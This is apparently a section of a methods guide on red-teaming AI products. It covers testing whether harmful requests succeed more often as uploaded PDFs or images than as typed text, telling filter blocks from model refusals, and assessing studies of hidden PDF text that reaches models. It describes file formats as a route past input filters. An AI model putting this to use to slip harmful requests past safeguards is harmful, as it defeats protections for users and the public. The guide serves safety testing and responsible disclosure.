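If the product returns a file, such as a slide deck or spreadsheet, a filter built for text has to extract the contents first, which involves many of the same difficulties as inspecting an upload. If the model can use tools, a filter on the final reply may also act too late. Blocking the reply does not recall an email the model has already sent, so the product has to check each action before the model carries it out.

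## Deciding whether the pipeline or the model failed

When a product refuses a typed request but answers the same request in a PDF, the model may have been less cautious with the file, or a filter may have had nothing to check. The difference could also come from chance or a badly matched test. A tester can separate these explanations by keeping the request the same, changing one part of the product at a time and recording each result.

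### A matched-format test

The tester writes each harmful request once and puts the same wording into every format, such as typed text, a screenshot, a PDF, a scan and a Word file. An upload usually needs a typed sentence that points to the file, so the typed version should include an equivalent sentence. Sending the typed request with a blank attachment shows whether the presence of a file changes the answer.

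The requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a published jailbreak study and found that some were ordinary questions, such as how adult websites' subscriptions work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A product should answer harmless prompts in every format, so including them inflates all the rates without testing the safeguards.

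Testing with requests from only one collection can also mislead. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, sent typed requests from two public collections to a small open model behind a filter. The model still answered 15 of 200 unsafe requests from XSTest but only 2 of 520 from AdvBench, which were much easier for the filter to recognise. A format test that used only AdvBench might produce too few harmful answers to compare the formats.

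Each harmful request also needs a harmless version to measure false refusals. If the harmless version has a checkable answer, such as the storage temperature printed next to a chemical's name, it can show whether the model could read the file. If a product correctly answers all 100 harmless requests when they are typed but only 95 when they are in PDFs, with no refusals or blocks, it is probably losing about 5% of the PDF content.

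Testers should start each attempt in a new conversation and mix the formats in random order over the same days. If they finish all the typed requests before starting on the PDFs, an update in between could look like an effect of the format. Account-level monitoring could have the same result if the earlier requests lead the company to restrict the account. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions that the company is working "account trust signals" into its safeguards, so two accounts could get different results from the same file.

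### How many runs and how many requests

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so testers often repeat requests. Liu and Ming gave 95% Wilson intervals for two of the possible results of their ten-run tests. The other two rows below use the same method.

| Successes in ten runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 28% |
| 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 8 | 49% to 94% |
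| 10 | 72% to 100% |

A product that answers a request a quarter of the time can still refuse it ten times in a row. Two files may have the same true success rate even if one succeeds ten times and the other eight.

Repeating a request is a poor substitute for testing more requests. If a tester runs each of $n$ requests $m$ times, and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same request, the results are worth about as much as

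$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. Most of Liu and Ming's files that succeeded at all did so in nearly every run, which implies a high $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.9$, running 100 requests ten times each gives 1,000 replies but only about as much information as 110 independent ones. A tester with a limited budget should usually add requests and repeat each one just enough to find the unstable results.

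Testers should report the average success rate per run. If they count only the best of ten runs, a request that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of being recorded as a success.

Using the same requests in both formats makes the comparison more precise, because the tester can ignore the requests that turned out the same way in each. Take the earlier example of 200 requests, with 12 harmful answers to typed text and 42 to PDFs. Suppose that 8 requests succeeded in both formats, $a = 4$ only when typed and $b = 34$ only as PDFs. The gap and its standard error are

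$$\text{Gap} = \frac{b - a}{n} = 15\%, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a + b - \frac{(b-a)^2}{n}} \approx 2.9\%.$$

The 95% interval is about 9 to 21 points, slightly narrower than the 8 to 22 points from treating the two formats as separate samples.

### Grading without knowing the format

Graders who know that a reply came from an upload may expect it to be harmful. The tester should therefore withhold the file and its format from the graders and, where possible, remove phrases such as "the attached document" from what they read. The graders then sort the replies into harmful answers, refusals, harmless answers and misreadings.

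Blinding does not remove errors that depend on the replies themselves. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly counts as successes, and FPR the share of other replies that it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In an invented example, a product fulfils 5% of harmful requests, whether typed or uploaded, and the judge correctly flags 90% of the harmful answers. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other replies to typed requests and 8% of the other replies to uploads, because replies to uploads often quote the file. The measured rates would be 6.4% for typed requests and 12.1% for uploads, and the judge's errors would account for the entire difference.

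A single accuracy figure for the judge would not reveal this problem. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each format.

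Automated scoring can overstate how often a model gives harmful answers, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari's check shows. Their software searched replies for 14 typical refusal phrases and counted almost everything else as an answer. By this count, the unfiltered model answered 73.2% of the harmful requests. One of the researchers then read 40 of these answers, chosen at random, and found that six were safe. If the sample is representative, the model gave harmful answers to about 62% of the requests, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 68%. The software also made the opposite mistake, counting a harmless reply about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

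### Telling a block from a refusal

A model's refusal and a filter's block can look the same to a user, but developer APIs often distinguish them. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's block comes with the stop reason "refusal", an input that fails validation returns an error, and a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. A test program that checks only for errors would miss the classifier's blocks, because the API reports them as successful responses.

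Anthropic's documentation is not fully consistent. A billing guide for Claude Fable 5 says that the model's own refusals also carry the stop reason "refusal", and that a separate category field shows which classifier blocked the request. But according to *Refusals and fallback*, that field can be empty when a refusal fits no named category. A tester should save the complete response and treat a refusal with no category as unclassified.

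Other companies provide similar information. For the Gemini API, Google documents one field for blocked prompts and another for blocked answers. The explanation can still be vague, since Google's *Safety and content filters* lists "other" and "unspecified" among the reasons for blocking a prompt. Microsoft's Azure cloud service can return each filter's category and severity rating, and whether it blocked anything. Inspect, the evaluation software from UK AISI (the AI Security Institute), records a classifier's block under a separate stop reason, along with the policy area.

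A filter can also change which model answers. In the Claude apps, when a classifier flags certain requests to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, a less capable Claude model answers instead. This switching is on by default in the apps, but developers must turn it on in the API, so a tester who compared the apps with the API without checking which model answered could be comparing different models. The app labels each reply with the model that produced it, and users can turn switching off.

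Even a new attempt may not reach the intended model. If a developer has turned on Anthropic's server-side switching, the API stores which model served a conversation for about an hour and can send later messages straight to that model. It identifies the conversation by a code computed from its earlier content, so it might also send an identical repeat request to that model. The simplest solution is to leave switching off during the test.

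A useful log therefore includes:

- the client (web, phone app, API or cloud host), the subscription plan and the account;
- the date, the model requested and the model named in the response;
- the exact file, the typed text and settings such as image detail;
- the complete response, including any stop reason or filter category.

The plan and date matter because ChatGPT's documented handling of images in PDFs used to depend on the plan and changed during 2026.

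### Success as a product of probabilities

An uploaded request gets a harmful answer only if four things happen: the content arrives ($A$), the input filter misses it ($M$), the model complies ($C$) and the output filter misses the answer ($D$). The probability of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(A)\,P(M \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, M)\,P(D \mid A, M, C).$$

Each vertical bar means "given that". For example, $P(C \mid A, M)$ is the probability that the model complies with a request that has arrived and passed the input filter.

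The following numbers are invented. The product's input filter works well on typed text but misses nearly everything in uploads.

| Stage | Typed | Uploaded | Uploaded ÷ typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content arrives | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The input filter misses it | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9.00 |
| The model complies | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| The output filter misses the answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| **A harmful answer reaches the user** | **0.6%** | **5.1%** | **8.55** |

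The attack success rate rises by a factor of about 8.6, although the model is equally likely to comply in both formats. The ratios in the last column multiply to give this overall change. The filter accounts for a ninefold increase and the lost content for a 5% reduction.

Based on the same numbers, the company could close the gap by extending its input filter to uploads. If the filter worked as well there as on typed text, the rate for uploads would fall to 0.57%. Retraining the model to comply half as often would reduce the rates to 0.3% for typed text and 2.6% for uploads, which is safer, but uploads would still succeed 8.6 times as often. Making the pipeline more reliable, so that all the content reached the model, would raise the rate for uploads to 5.4%.

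Small tests can easily miss a gap like this. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly 210 requests per format, by a conventional calculation.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari published counts that allow the same calculation for a real filter, though only for typed requests. They used Jev, a model that estimates the probability that a text is harmful. In one configuration, Jev blocked high-scoring requests, let low-scoring ones through, and checked the answers to the rest.

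| Stage | Requests remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 720 | — |
| Passed the input filter | 59 | 8.2% |
| Answered by the model | 47 | 79.7% |
| Reached the user | 40 | 85.1% |

The product of the three shares is 5.6%, the same as 40 out of 720. Without a filter, the model answered 73.2% of all the requests, compared with 79.7% of those that got past the filter. Only 59 requests got past it, so the difference could be due to chance, but it illustrates why the probabilities have to be conditional. If the model tends to miss the same requests as the filter, multiplying rates from separate tests would underestimate the danger.

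Usually only the company running the product can count what happens to requests at every stage. An outsider can estimate how often uploaded content reaches the model by using harmless versions of the test files, and can count blocks if the API reports them. But if the input filter blocks a request before the model runs, nobody learns how the model would have responded, and if the output filter withholds an answer, the user can't read it.

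### Changing one part at a time

A tester who can't observe the stages directly can change one of them and see whether the gap changes.

| Change | What stays the same | Can an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Send the file through the API instead of the web chat | File, question and model name | Yes, but filters, tools and standing instructions may change too |
| Paste the extracted text by hand | Wording, client and model | Yes, if the tester's software extracts the same text as the product |
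| Turn the filters off | File, client and model | Partly, on some cloud services |
| Use another model with the same pipeline | File and client | Yes, but its filters and default settings may differ |
| Replay stored inputs and answers | Everything except the chosen part | Only with a self-hosted model |

#### Pasting the text

Pasting the extracted text into the prompt tests its wording without the file. If the product refuses the pasted text as reliably as the original typed request but answers the upload, the extracted wording is probably not the cause. The cause could be the page images, a filter that isn't connected to uploads, or a label that marks the text as a document. If the pasted text gets harmful answers as often as the upload does, extraction has probably changed the words in a way that weakens a safeguard, for example by misspelling a term that a filter looks for.

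The tester can't be sure that they pasted the right text, since different PDF programs can extract different text from the same file. Information the product displays may not help. In one of Liu and Ming's tests, Kimi's web chat indicated that it had used a particular PDF library, but the final answer did not match the text that library had extracted. Asking the product to copy out a harmless twin word for word is a better check, although the model could read the text from the page image or correct it while copying.

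#### Turning filters off

In the invented example, turning off both filters would raise the attack success rates to 20% for typed requests and 19% for uploads. The gap would disappear, which would show that the filters caused it. If the model were more likely to answer uploads than typed requests, a gap would remain.

Some outsiders can run this test. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, Azure customers can adjust the filters for prompts and answers separately. Microsoft can also report what a filter detected when a customer has set it not to block. A single call can then show both the filter's result and the model's reply, so chance variation between calls can't affect the comparison.

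Turning Azure's content filters off completely takes more than changing a setting. In *Regarding opting out of Azure OpenAI content filtering* (9 Spl, 2023), a customer asked how to stop Azure from blocking ordinary survey responses, and a Microsoft employee replied that they had to submit a form. People outside Microsoft can sometimes get unfiltered access, since the Cisco researchers who compared typed and rendered prompts used models on Azure with the guardrails off.

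Filters may still be active when a model is used through an API. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API's adjustable filters are off by default, but its protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that check inputs and outputs for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A low success rate for attacks on that subject through Anthropic's API could therefore be due to the classifiers, the model or both.

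Anthropic also states that the checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files. This gives outsiders some reason to doubt that uploads to those models bypass the filters altogether. However, the company does not specify which version of a PDF the checks examine, so a filter could still miss part of a file.

#### Changing the model

If several models behind one pipeline show the same format gap, shared file handling or a shared filter is a likely cause. If only one does, the model itself is the most likely cause, but switching models may also change other parts of the pipeline. For example, the default detail of page images in OpenAI's API differs between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so the tester should set it explicitly. Anthropic sets its safeguards separately for each model and subject, so switching between Claude models can also change the filter.

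#### Replaying stored data

A company could avoid most of these complications by storing each upload's extracted text, page images, filter scores and model reply before any output filter acts. It could then give the filter the typed wording in place of the extracted text and count how many more requests the filter blocks. Cognetti and Krishnamachari took a similar approach. They generated one reply to each request, stored it with the filter's scores, and then calculated what every filter setting would have done, so differences between the settings could not come from the model giving a different reply.

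### The same model through different routes

The best published comparisons of this kind are in Liu and Ming's study of PDFs whose extracted text differs from the text visible on the page. They tested seven services through their official APIs and sent the same 25 kinds of PDF through the companies' web chats. The table shows how many of the 25 affected the answers.

| Service | Official API | Web chat |
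|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

The web chat was more exposed than the API for two services, less exposed for four and equally exposed for one. The two Qwen tests also used different models, because Qwen-Long is available only through the API. The web test used Qwen 3.5.

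Gemini 3 had by far the largest difference. The protection in its web chat failed in the 120-page test (21 exposed cases), although the planted text and the question were the same as in the short version. A change in file handling explains this much better than a change in the model's judgement.

The smaller differences are less certain because one unusual reply could change a total by one. Equal totals can also hide differences because a service may fix one problem and introduce another.

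#### Cloud hosts and model versions

Changing the cloud host made a difference for one of the two models tested. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 cases through OpenAI's API but 17 through Azure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exposed to 15 cases whether through Anthropic's API or Amazon Bedrock.

Three of the four cases that disappeared with GPT-5.4 on Azure involved hidden text, and the fourth involved reading order. Those three were also the only cases that disappeared on OpenAI's own API between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A small change in file handling could explain both results. Someone who tested only the two model versions on OpenAI's API might have concluded that GPT-5.5 was better at ignoring hidden text.

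By contrast, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ considerably in capability, but all three were exposed to the same 15 of the 25 cases. There are 3,268,760 possible sets of 15. Some overlap would be expected even with different pipelines, because some cases work on almost every service, but an exact match among all three models strongly suggests that they share a pipeline.

Liu and Ming also tested Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run models on a user's own computer. They could inspect the text that each program gave to its model instead of inferring it from the answers. The altered text was present in 16 cases with Ollama and 17 with LM Studio, similar to the commercial APIs. This is the most direct evidence that file handling alone can produce such results, because the researchers recorded them before any model replied.

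Together, these comparisons indicate that the pipeline is the likely cause. Exposure often differed between routes to a model of the same name, but switching Anthropic's model on the same route did not change it. A web chat may also use different standing instructions or tools, so comparing it with the API doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of text extraction.

#### Why the results don't measure refusal

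The planted claims were harmless, so these results don't show whether the models would refuse a harmful request in a file. Liu and Ming explicitly exclude refusal from the study. Their results mainly concern whether the content arrives, which is $P(A)$ in the product of probabilities, and whether the model then uses it as part of the document.

How many of the 25 cases a service is exposed to does not determine whether it would refuse the harmful requests that reach it. To find out, a tester would have to send harmful requests and their twins through the same routes and count blocks and refusals separately.

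### Wording a finding

A finding should name the part of the product that the test isolated, and no more.

| Result | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| One web chat answers more requests in PDFs than as typed text | "This product had a format gap for these requests on these dates." |
| The gap disappears when the filters are off | "The filters caused most of the gap in this configuration." |
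| The gap remains with the filters off, and the model reads both formats equally well | "The model refused these requests less often in PDFs." |
| Several models on one route fail on the same files, but one of them succeeds on another route | "Shared file handling is the likely cause." |
| A harmless claim from the text layer appears in a summary | "Text that is not visible on the page can reach the model." |

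With the invented figures for 200 requests, a complete report might read: "Between 2 and 6 November, the product's web chat gave harmful answers to 12 of 200 typed requests and to 42 of the same requests uploaded as PDFs, a gap of 15 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 21). It correctly answered 97% of harmless PDFs with the same layout. We did not test the model without the product's filters." This report shows that the product gave harmful answers more often when requests were uploaded as PDFs than when they were typed, but the cause is still unknown.

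Such a test can't show that a company doesn't filter PDFs. If a tester sees no blocks in 200 uploads, the filter's true block rate for similar files could still be almost 2%, and the filter might cover subjects that the test left out. The test also can't show that the model is unsafe with PDFs in general, because other products use the same model with a different pipeline. Liu and Ming are similarly cautious, treating their results as evidence of which version of a document reached the model, not of which library the service used to extract it.

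### Whom to notify

The tester should first report the fault to the company that operates the product, because it can examine the logs and change the pipeline. If the fault appears only on one cloud host, the tester should notify both the host and the model's developer. If an open-source program extracts the wrong text on the tester's own computer, the tester should also tell the program's maintainers, since many products may use it.

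Before submitting their paper, Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven companies through security, safety or product-feedback channels. They sent PDFs with invented, harmless content, described the threat and suggested remedies. They don't treat the companies' replies as confirmation that a product is affected. Anthropic has a responsible disclosure policy, listed in the menu beside its *Handling stop reasons*. The company asks app users to choose "Send feedback" when Claude wrongly blocks a harmless request.

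A useful report includes the log, the rates for each format and a harmless file that reproduces the conversion problem. If the company needs the harmful requests to investigate, the tester can send them privately and publish only the rates. After a repair, the tester and the company should both rerun the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts.
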